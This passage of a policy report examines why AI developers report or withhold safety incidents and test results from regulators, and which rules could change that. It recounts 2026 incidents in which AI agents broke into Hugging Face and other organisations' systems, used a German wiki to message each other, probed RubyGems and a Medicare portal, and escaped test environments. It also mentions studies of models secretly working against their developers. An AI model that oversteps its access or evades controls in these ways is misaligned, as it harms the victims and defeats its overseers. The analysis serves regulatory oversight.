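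A developer may, however, write a long report in good faith. In the same model, complex documents can convey more precise information, and the AI Office needs details that would not interest an ordinary reader. If the office has enough expert staff, a long report may serve it better than a short one. Gauci warns that the Act could produce "symbolic compliance", but a regulator can make that harder by asking precise questions about a long document.

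### Studies of companies that must report

Other industries offer evidence on whether companies disclose bad news when rules tell them to. American listed companies are supposed to disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, but managers have some discretion in judging which ones matter. Levi, Amir and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks they withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 0.7% after companies disclosed an attack and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed one.

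From these reactions, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) estimates that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. If so, many disclosures only confirm a suspicion. The paper recommends that regulators consider stricter disclosure rules. It can't count attacks that nobody discovered, so it may understate the problem. The difference between 3.6% and 0.7% also doesn't measure the penalty for secrecy, because the companies seem to have withheld the more severe attacks.

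Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that when state law clearly required companies to report attacks, managers were less likely to trade on the information before disclosing it than when the reporting threshold depended on their own judgement. The study measured insider trading, not how complete the reports were, but it supports the suspicion that people take advantage of vague thresholds.

Disclosure can be expensive even for an honest company. *Cyber Incidents* (2026) summarises an industry study by ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate covering companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, from 2022 to 2024. Those that reported significant cyber incidents underperformed the market by nearly 5% on average, and the gap grew over time. Part of that loss presumably came from the attacks rather than the reports. A confidential report to the AI Office should cost a developer less, since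 investors would not see it.

Medical device reporting offers a test of whether companies comply with a firm legal duty to report by a deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. There were more than 4.4 million, including 13,587 about deaths and 1.55 million about injuries, according to *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* (Becker's Hospital Review). Manufacturers had 30 days to report and missed the deadline in 13.6% of cases. More than two-thirds of the late reports arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

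Schneider (2025), in *Study*, notes that nearly 30% of all reports were late or had missing or invalid dates, so the regulator could not confirm that manufacturers had sent them on time. Three manufacturers were responsible for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025).

Most reports arrived on time and many described serious harm, which contradicts the idea that companies ignore mandatory reporting. But the study could only examine events that manufacturers eventually reported, and it can't show whether they delayed deliberately. The concentration among three companies is a concern for AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, and one that reports late could leave the Office unaware of a large share of the known dangers.

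People with no product to protect also fail to report problems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) combined surveys of health professionals about problems with medical devices. On average, about 45% had encountered a problem, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from partly different surveys with widely varying results. Still, it suggests that some silence is not calculated, and a developer's staff may likewise fail to report because they are busy or unsure what they should report.

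### Reasons to report anyway

Reporting can free a company from a hidden liability. The Commission has five years to fine a breach, and in that time employees may leave, perhaps for rivals, and investors may ask about legal risks. A developer planning to go public might accept a delay now rather than discover during the share sale that a former employee has kept the test results. This argument is strongest where the duty to report is clear, since a company gains less certainty by reporting something the law may not require.

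Developers also deal with the AI Office repeatedly. If officials discover one omission, they could examine every later report more closely and become more likely to find anything else the company left out. The company could also lose the AI Office's trust, which under the Code can earn a signatory extra time to submit its full Model Report. If losing that extra time would delay four future launches at a cost of €50 million each, the company has another €200 million at stake. Adding this to the maximum fine lowers the chance of discovery above which reporting is the better choice from about 17% to 12.5%.

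A developer that already tests carefully may want strict rules that also apply to its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that delaying a release for more testing can lose a company market share if less cautious rivals go ahead. If every developer had to delay after a similar result, each would lose fewer customers by being honest. If half of the €100 million cost of the delay comes from customers who switch to a rival, a rule that also delayed the rival could cut the cost to €50 million. Once the rules exist, however, each developer still gains if it alone evades them.

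Staff can change a company's decision without contacting the authorities. AI researchers with rare skills can find other jobs, and some chose their employer because of its promises about safety. If managers expect a few of them to resign over a hidden result, the loss may outweigh the benefit of an earlier launch. This pressure depends on the staff knowing about the result and having somewhere better to go.

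The people who run these companies may also want to prevent a disaster. This motive is hard to measure, but it should be taken into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. Even a company that gives harm to others half the weight of its own losses would value the report in the earlier example at €100 million, enough to cover the cost of the delay.

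Companies do disclose bad news in practice. Bertomeu and colleagues examined managers' earnings forecasts and found a substantial number of negative surprises, which older theories would have ruled out. They argue that the cost of disclosure varies between companies, so some reveal bad news while others hide better news. Financial forecasts are much easier to compare and check than safety results, so the finding shows that such disclosure is possible, but not how common it would be among AI developers.

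### When silence is likely to win

A developer is unlikely to disclose anything meaningful when few people know about a danger, no clear rule requires a report, reporting would delay a valuable launch, and the company's leaders care little about harm outside the company. The near miss with the hospital passwords could meet all of these conditions. If a dozen employees know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery is about 11%. The Act requires no report, so a company that was found out could lose contracts but would probably not be fined. Using the earlier figures, reporting would be more profitable than silence only if the chance of discovery exceeded 25%.

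Even a self-interested developer would report the attack that ruined a warehouse full of medicines, because it could hardly expect to keep the attack secret. The victim, the customer and perhaps the police know about it, and the law requires a report. The developer might still send the report late or say little about the cause.

The pathogen test falls between these cases. A signatory has promised to include the result in its Model Report, and outside evaluators or the Commission's own experts could find the same weakness, so omitting the result would be risky for the company. Describing it in reassuring terms is safer. The Office would then probably receive the score, but it might not learn how little effort the developer had put into making the model fail.

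## What did developers tell governments in 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their most serious known incidents before the public learned that the companies were involved. Governments heard about several other incidents weeks or months late, and may not have heard from the developer. Late detection explains much of the delay, and there is little sign that contracts caused it. But outsiders rarely know when a developer's staff first noticed a problem, so they often can't tell whether the developer found it late or chose not to report it.

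When the EU duty to report incidents began in August 2025, developers had published little about how they would do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of companies' safety practices, found no information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. The incidents with known dates are all from 2026.

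### Seven incidents and their dates

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April | Probably late July | Commission: before 30 July, exact date unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before 5 September, exact date unknown | Commission: by 7 September, but reports conflict | From late August; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
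| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unknown | AI Office: aware by 18 September, but without a formal report | 11 September |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, when Google confirmed it after a press report |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Australia: 10 September; AI Office: unknown | Late September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Police: by 16 July, from the victim; Commission: before 21 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
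| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI acted fastest in the Hugging Face case. Its technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its own role to 20 July. OpenAI announced its role the next day. Commission officials later said the company had told them before the public knew, so if these dates are right, the Commission heard within about a day of the discovery. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the first contact was the formal report.

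OpenAI would have had trouble keeping this incident secret. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught the attack itself, published an account on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that Hugging Face's co-founder later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI's quick report is therefore little evidence of how it would handle an incident that nobody else could detect.

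OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended, which looks like late detection. A contract with an outside tester is unlikely to explain the delay, because the attack came from OpenAI's own internal evaluation.

OpenAI had grounds to argue that the AI Act didn't apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. However, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts were still debating in September whether the Act should change to cover models in testing. OpenAI reported the attack anyway, so doubt about whether the Act applied does not explain any delay here.

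### The German wiki and RubyGems

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to post messages to each other. Four security researchers who investigated counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, about nine weeks after the activity ended. Late detection probably explains the first part of the delay, since The Next Web reports that none of the monitoring in place caught the activity. It can't explain the rest, because OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to Reuters' finding cited by The Next Web.

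OpenAI may have stayed silent later because the rules did not cover the episode. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so the case does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident or fall under any of the Code's deadlines. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, because news of a second incident so soon after the Hugging Face attack would have been embarrassing. The evidence doesn't show whether the company considered the episode harmless or hoped nobody would notice. There is no sign that a contract played a part.

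Reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the Commission of the wiki incident. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story of 7 September, relies on Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who would not give the report's date. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The conflict may have arisen because Regnier, as EFE quotes him, confirmed "an incident report" without specifying which incident it covered. Reuters' reading that he meant the wiki incident seems more natural, since he had just been discussing the wiki.

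The RubyGems incident took place in May and became public on 11 September, when independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in the software repository. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, it probably had no duty to report the incident.

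Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the RubyGems activity. Legal scope would then be the main reason it did not report the latter. But OpenAI has not said when it learned of the RubyGems activity, and if it found out only in September, it could not have reported it in May. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such events faster and disclosed several more of them.

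### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows most clearly what a developer did after learning of an incident. OpenAI's agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Late detection explains the delay until August, but not the next 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

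OpenAI may have needed some of that time to find out which system its agents had reached and what they had seen. Its lawyers may have wanted to check the facts first, or its managers may have hoped to avoid more bad publicity. The published dates fit all of these explanations. Confidentiality is a weak explanation, because the Australian government was responsible for the portal and OpenAI would not normally need anyone else's permission to warn it.

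It is also unclear whether OpenAI should have told the AI Office. The portal was outside the EU, though the same model could have caused similar trouble inside the EU. The Code's five-day limit would have applied only if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. In that case, the limit would have expired before 10 September even if it had started on 31 August.

### Anthropic and Irregular

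Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests went back to April. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* says that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's disclosure. If that disclosure did prompt the review, Anthropic searched its records, identified the three cases, and informed the Commission and the public within nine days. Most of the delay came before the review, when Anthropic apparently hadn't noticed the incidents.

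A contract could have contributed to that. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misconfigured the test environment. If Irregular noticed the problem first, its agreement with Anthropic might have prevented it from telling anyone else. It might also have left unclear which company had to check the test runs, which would look like late detection to outsiders.

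The evidence for either possibility is thin, because the terms of the agreement are not public. Anthropic could search its records of the tests, so the contract did not keep the information from it. Any promise to consult Irregular before disclosure could have caused a delay of only a few days, not three months. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, may learn more, because it said in October that it was asking developers and their testing partners what safeguards and risk assessments they had in place at the time.

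### Meta and Google

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, six days after Anthropic. It may have checked its own tests after seeing what its rivals had found, in which case late detection would explain the delay. Without the date of the incident or of its discovery, nobody outside Meta can calculate the length of the delay. Meta has not signed the Code, so it had no fixed deadline to meet. The ICO has questioned Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic but has not published their answers.

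Google's case looks worse because Google confirmed the May incident only after a press report. If its staff had known since May, Google probably either read the law narrowly or wanted to avoid bad publicity. If they learned of it from journalists, the problem was that Google had failed to detect it. Google might also have told a government in confidence months earlier. The public record does not show which of these explanations is true, and it contains no evidence about contracts in either company's case.

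### The incidents nobody heard about

These seven cases are a biased sample, because incidents that developers successfully kept quiet are not in the public record. Outsiders helped to expose at least four of the seven: the victim in the Hugging Face case, researchers in the wiki and RubyGems cases, and journalists in the Google case. All four left traces that someone outside the company could find, unlike a near miss such as the hospital passwords in the earlier example. None of the seven appears to involve a developer volunteering a bad test result before any harm occurred.

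California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing, and the case gives some idea of how much may be missing. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the case materials mention at least 80 cyber incidents, including ones involving Hugging Face, RubyGems, DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites. The attorney general's office says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems, but that most of these episodes had not become public.

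If that is correct, OpenAI told its victims more than it told the public. The figure doesn't show how many of the incidents OpenAI reported to the AI Office. It is an allegation and may count a single episode more than once. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that affects every large developer.

OpenAI accounts for four of the seven cases in the table. It may have had more incidents than its rivals, but researchers and prosecutors have also examined it more closely since July. A company with few known incidents may be safer, less closely watched or better at keeping incidents secret.

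### What the Commission asked and what it received

The Commission did not initially name the companies that received its first formal requests in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

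Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab48 says the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Mondaq says the more than 30 companies received a separate request about copyright and training data, and it gives no number for the safety request. The safety request covered outside testing, monitoring after release, and whether models run in environments they can't escape.

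The recipients of the safety request had replied by 9 November, when Virkkunen spoke to journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still analysing their answers. On 6 November, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

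Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the Office, but the Office lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her account supports late detection as one cause of the gaps. It also shows that individual incident reports are limited, because the Office had received several and still could not say how many incidents there had been.

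The dates of these requests are not entirely clear. By 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described an EU investigation into the two companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the questions about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen dates them to November. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had the replies by 24 November. If the second request went out on 6 November, the companies answered it within 18 days.

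The Commission had made no finding and imposed no fine by early December. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They suggested that it could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, in which case the Act's exemption for research and testing might not apply. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Even if the sources are right about the Commission's plans, that would not show that either company broke the law.

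American authorities began demanding records at about the same time. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October in an investigation it had opened in September. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also subpoenaed both companies for records of safety incidents. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

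California filed its lawsuit about six weeks after the subpoena. It is unclear how many of the 80 alleged incidents came from documents that OpenAI had to hand over. If many did, the subpoena revealed far more than the company's public statements had.

Officials' responses can also discourage developers from being candid. In October, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch, Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about the dangers of AI might be part of their marketing, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not sell it. The second remark is reasonable as policy, but it could lead developers to conclude that officials will hold frank descriptions of serious risks against them, and to describe those risks in milder terms.

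### OpenAI, Anthropic and model access

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos, but Anthropic may not have refused it. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that the meetings with Anthropic had not yet included any discussion of access. According to The Decoder, a Commission spokesman avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos at all.

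OpenAI had commercial reasons to offer access, since doing so could help it find users and improve its relations with a regulator. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for working with governments, sent the offer to the Commission and member states with a plan to spread the company's defensive tools in Europe. A month earlier, the Commission had said that it should regulate ChatGPT as a large online search engine. These motives don't make the offer less useful to the Commission, but the offer is weak evidence that OpenAI would be equally open about information that could hurt the company.

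Anthropic was limiting Mythos to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies at the time, but the British institute had tested it, so Anthropic was not withholding the model from every government. Anthropic may have been worried about security, or may have preferred the British institute because of its experience. The public statements and the sequence of events don't show which reason mattered more, or whether agreements with its partners restricted what Anthropic could offer.

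### The White House and Britain's institute

Developers may also withhold a model from one government because another asks them to. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until American officials had tested them. Enikos, a Greek news site that relays the report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the United States wanted to examine each model and protect its own systems before partners received it.

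Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute. In its announcement, it said that the model was available only to a group of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as soon as possible. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access, but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Neither company explained its position to Politico.

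The Trump administration had already claimed a larger role in model releases. DW reports that in June the president ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These reviews may be slow because, according to Enikos, the American testing centre had only a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director. Each delay there would also delay the British tests.

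British testing is voluntary, so Anthropic broke no British rule by waiting. The EU's Code has an exception for national security laws, but it probably doesn't let a developer leave information out of its Model Report because of an informal request like the White House's.

### Missing training-data summaries

The AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries that followed the Commission's template. They assessed the few summaries that existed, five in all, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Hugging Face and Swiss AI, a developer of open models, clearly met the standard with far fewer resources than the leading companies.

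A company knows whether it has published a summary, so late detection can't explain this silence. Contracts with data suppliers might limit some details in a summary, but they would not normally prevent a company from publishing one. The Act's transition period is a better excuse for older models, but it does not cover models released since August 2025.

Commercial interest is the best explanation here. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that developers want to give rivals and the public as little valuable information as possible, and that secrecy about training data also helps them avoid liability. They point out that the Commission could not yet enforce the duty when they wrote, so a company that published nothing faced no fine. Their evidence comes from outside the companies and includes no internal discussions, but the other explanations are much weaker here than in the hacking cases.

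The Commission's requests about training data in August 2026 suggest that many companies had still not published summaries of that data after a year. According to Mondaq, the companies that received requests had also stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. A company that had joined the talks but published nothing would not have received a request, so more companies may have been missing summaries than received requests.

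## Which rules could bring out more information without exposing secrets?

Contracts that forbid disclosure, fear of leaks and commercial interests can all keep companies from sharing information, and a single rule can rarely address all three. Permission to report, for example, would not persuade a company that has commercial reasons to stay silent, and a larger fine would not prevent leaks. Six arrangements could help. California has adopted parts of one, leading developers are testing another, and the other four would need new rules or new policy from the European Commission.

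### Contract terms that permit reports

A standard clause could allow either party to tell the AI Office about a systemic risk, a serious incident or a near miss without giving notice first, whatever else the contract says. In the example of the ruined medicines, the developer could meet the five-day deadline without breaking its promise of ten days' notice, and it could also report a break-in that caused no damage. In an evaluator's contract, the same clause would let the evaluator send a worrying result to the Office while the developer was still disputing it.

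The EU already requires contract terms of this kind in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contracts with its technology suppliers must oblige the supplier to cooperate with the bank's regulators. Because every bank needs this term, no supplier can win business by promising more secrecy. The Commission could draft similar wording for AI, and a revised Code of Practice could commit signatories to using it. Most existing contracts would change only at renewal.

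Customers who fear disclosure may insist that the developer keep no logs, or switch to models they run themselves. A narrow clause would ease much of this fear. It could let the developer share only the facts needed to explain the danger, and only with authorities that have a legal duty of confidentiality, and it could require the developer to tell the customer soon afterwards. But because the clause permits disclosure without requiring it, a developer with a commercial reason to stay silent could ignore it.

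### Redactions that a developer must explain

California lets developers remove secrets from the documents they publish, but they must account for what they removed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a general safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

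A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the full text for five years. In the pathogen example, the developer could publish the result of its March test but black out the paragraph identifying the stage of the work at which the model was most helpful. A note might explain that the paragraph would help someone make a weapon. Readers would know that something was removed and why, and an investigator could later compare the note with the original.

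This reduces the fear of leaks, since the secret never leaves the company. But the company judges its own redactions, and it has to describe them only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A description as vague as "commercially sensitive technical details" might be enough. The clause also doesn't require anyone to check the full text, so the attorney general would probably have to obtain it by subpoena or in a lawsuit. The five-year rule does make a later check possible. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An outside reviewer could check the redactions sooner, as METR has done for some of Anthropic's reports.

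The EU could use this rule for public summaries and evaluators' reports, where the Code allows signatories to leave out information. It would add little to the Model Report, because signatories may not remove trade secrets from it.

### What California and New York keep confidential

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may add to the report later, whereas the EU's Code requires updates and a final analysis.

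Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. Only state employees with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The EU has no close equivalent to these summaries, because a Model Report is due only when a company releases the model.

The incident reports, the summaries and protected reports from employees are exempt from California's public records law. A developer therefore knows before it reports that a journalist or rival cannot obtain the document by requesting it, while in the EU the Commission may have to justify withholding each passage. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California may still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though it must consider the risk to trade secrets.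 The exemption also prevents outsiders from seeing whether officials acted on a warning, and the anonymised annual summaries will reveal little about that.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Only one category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into that category. The case of the hospital passwords would probably not qualify.

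The penalties are also far too small to outweigh the €100 million delay in the earlier example. The maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in most respects but requires an incident report within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The shorter deadline gives officials more time to respond, but a developer will often know little about the cause after three days. Wei and Heim suggest requiring developers to report severe incidents in phases, as the EU's Code does.

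### A clearing house for warnings

In 2024, researchers proposed a clearing house for the US government, an office that would collect warnings and pass on to each recipient only what it needs. They modelled it loosely on the way security specialists report software flaws before publishing them. Developers, evaluators, employees and members of the public would report dangerous capabilities to one coordinator. The coordinator would forward each report to the agencies responsible for that type of risk, such as the health department for biological weapons. Those agencies could then involve companies able to help.

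In the pathogen example, health officials would need to know which disease the model could help to spread, so they could prepare treatments. Companies that make DNA to order would need to know which orders to examine more closely, and other developers would need to know which type of question had got past the safeguards. None of them would need to know the model's architecture, and most wouldn't need the developer's name.

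The proposal protects trade secrets mainly by not collecting them. Reports would include test results, safeguards and the amount of computing used, but not the architecture, training data or training techniques. The researchers estimated that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

The United States already has a single place to report some other dangers. Wei and Heim describe the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each one to the right agency. AI developers have had no equivalent. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Google aimed to tell "appropriate government authorities" about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Anthropic had promised to notify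 "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level. Neither promise specified which office would receive the warning, and the institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

An office that holds every warning would be an obvious target for spies. The proposal would collect only the minimum information and restrict access to it. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses is valuable to an attacker even without any trade secrets. In Europe, though, the AI Office already holds documents that are more sensitive than those a clearing house would need.

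Deciding who should run it would be harder. Wei and Heim find that people tend to trust a recipient that has no power to punish them, and that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that might make them look bad. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, might suit the role better than the AI Office because it doesn't enforce the AI Act, and the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 already requires it to run a platform for reports of exploited software flaws. But ENISA could not order a developer to withdraw a model, so the rules would have to specify in advance which dangers it must report to the Office, along with the developer's name.

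### Protection for companies that report promptly

A regulator can also encourage reporting by promising not to fine companies for violations they promptly disclose. The US aviation regulator does this for individual pilots. The US Environmental Protection Agency's policy is a closer model because it covers companies. A company that discovers its own violation can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it reports the violation within 21 days, corrects it, normally within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify, and the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

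The Commission could probably adopt a similar policy without changing the AI Act, because Article 101 permits fines but doesn't require them. Suppose that reporting a danger would cost a developer €100 million in delay and an expected €60 million in fines, while being caught staying silent would cost it €1 billion. A purely self-interested developer would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 16%. Protection from the fine would lower that figure to 10%, since the developer would still bear the cost of delay. The Commission could not protect the developer from lawsuits by victims.

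This kind of promise could excuse negligence. If a prompt report cancels the fine, a developer might run careless tests and report whatever goes wrong. The promise therefore needs conditions that exclude negligence. In the hospital example, a developer that had connected a test to a live network by mistake could qualify for protection the first time, but not if it repeated the mistake or had ignored a warning from its own engineers. Protection should also never cover a failure to reduce the danger after the report. Near misses are the easiest case because nobody was harmed. Wei and Heim report a consensus among safety researchers that regulators should not punish people for reporting their own near misses.

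The conditions would also have to be precise. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to give the regulator. They denied that defects existed and answered questions in confusing language, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified. An AI developer could similarly dispute when it "discovered" an incident, so it should have to keep a dated record of when its staff first raised the problem.

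### Inspection from outside

The four arrangements so far depend on the developer or someone else deciding to come forward. Inspectors can look for themselves, which weakens companies' commercial reasons for staying silent and lets the secrets stay on their premises. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An audit typically checks whether a company did what it promised, so it could reveal a skipped safety test or an omitted result. But a yearly audit can come months after a release, and no audit results will exist for some time.

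Britain relies on developers to give access to their models voluntarily. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading developers agreed to let what is now the AI Security Institute test their models before release. The institute runs its own tests, so it doesn't have to trust a company's account of its results, and it obtained access to Mythos months before the EU did. But a developer can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The European Commission can demand access under Article 92, though it has less experience of testing than the institute.

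### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who publish their conclusions.

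By mid-October, Anthropic had begun to give METR this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, says the six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms are considerably better than those for METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report.

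METR was the only evaluator on the highest of three levels at Anthropic, and the others have less freedom. Those on the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those on the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

OpenAI moved more slowly, and its first steps caused a dispute. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an evaluator with full access to documents will learn less if staff are afraid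 to explain them.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms they and OpenAI have announced. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

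Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Usefully, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

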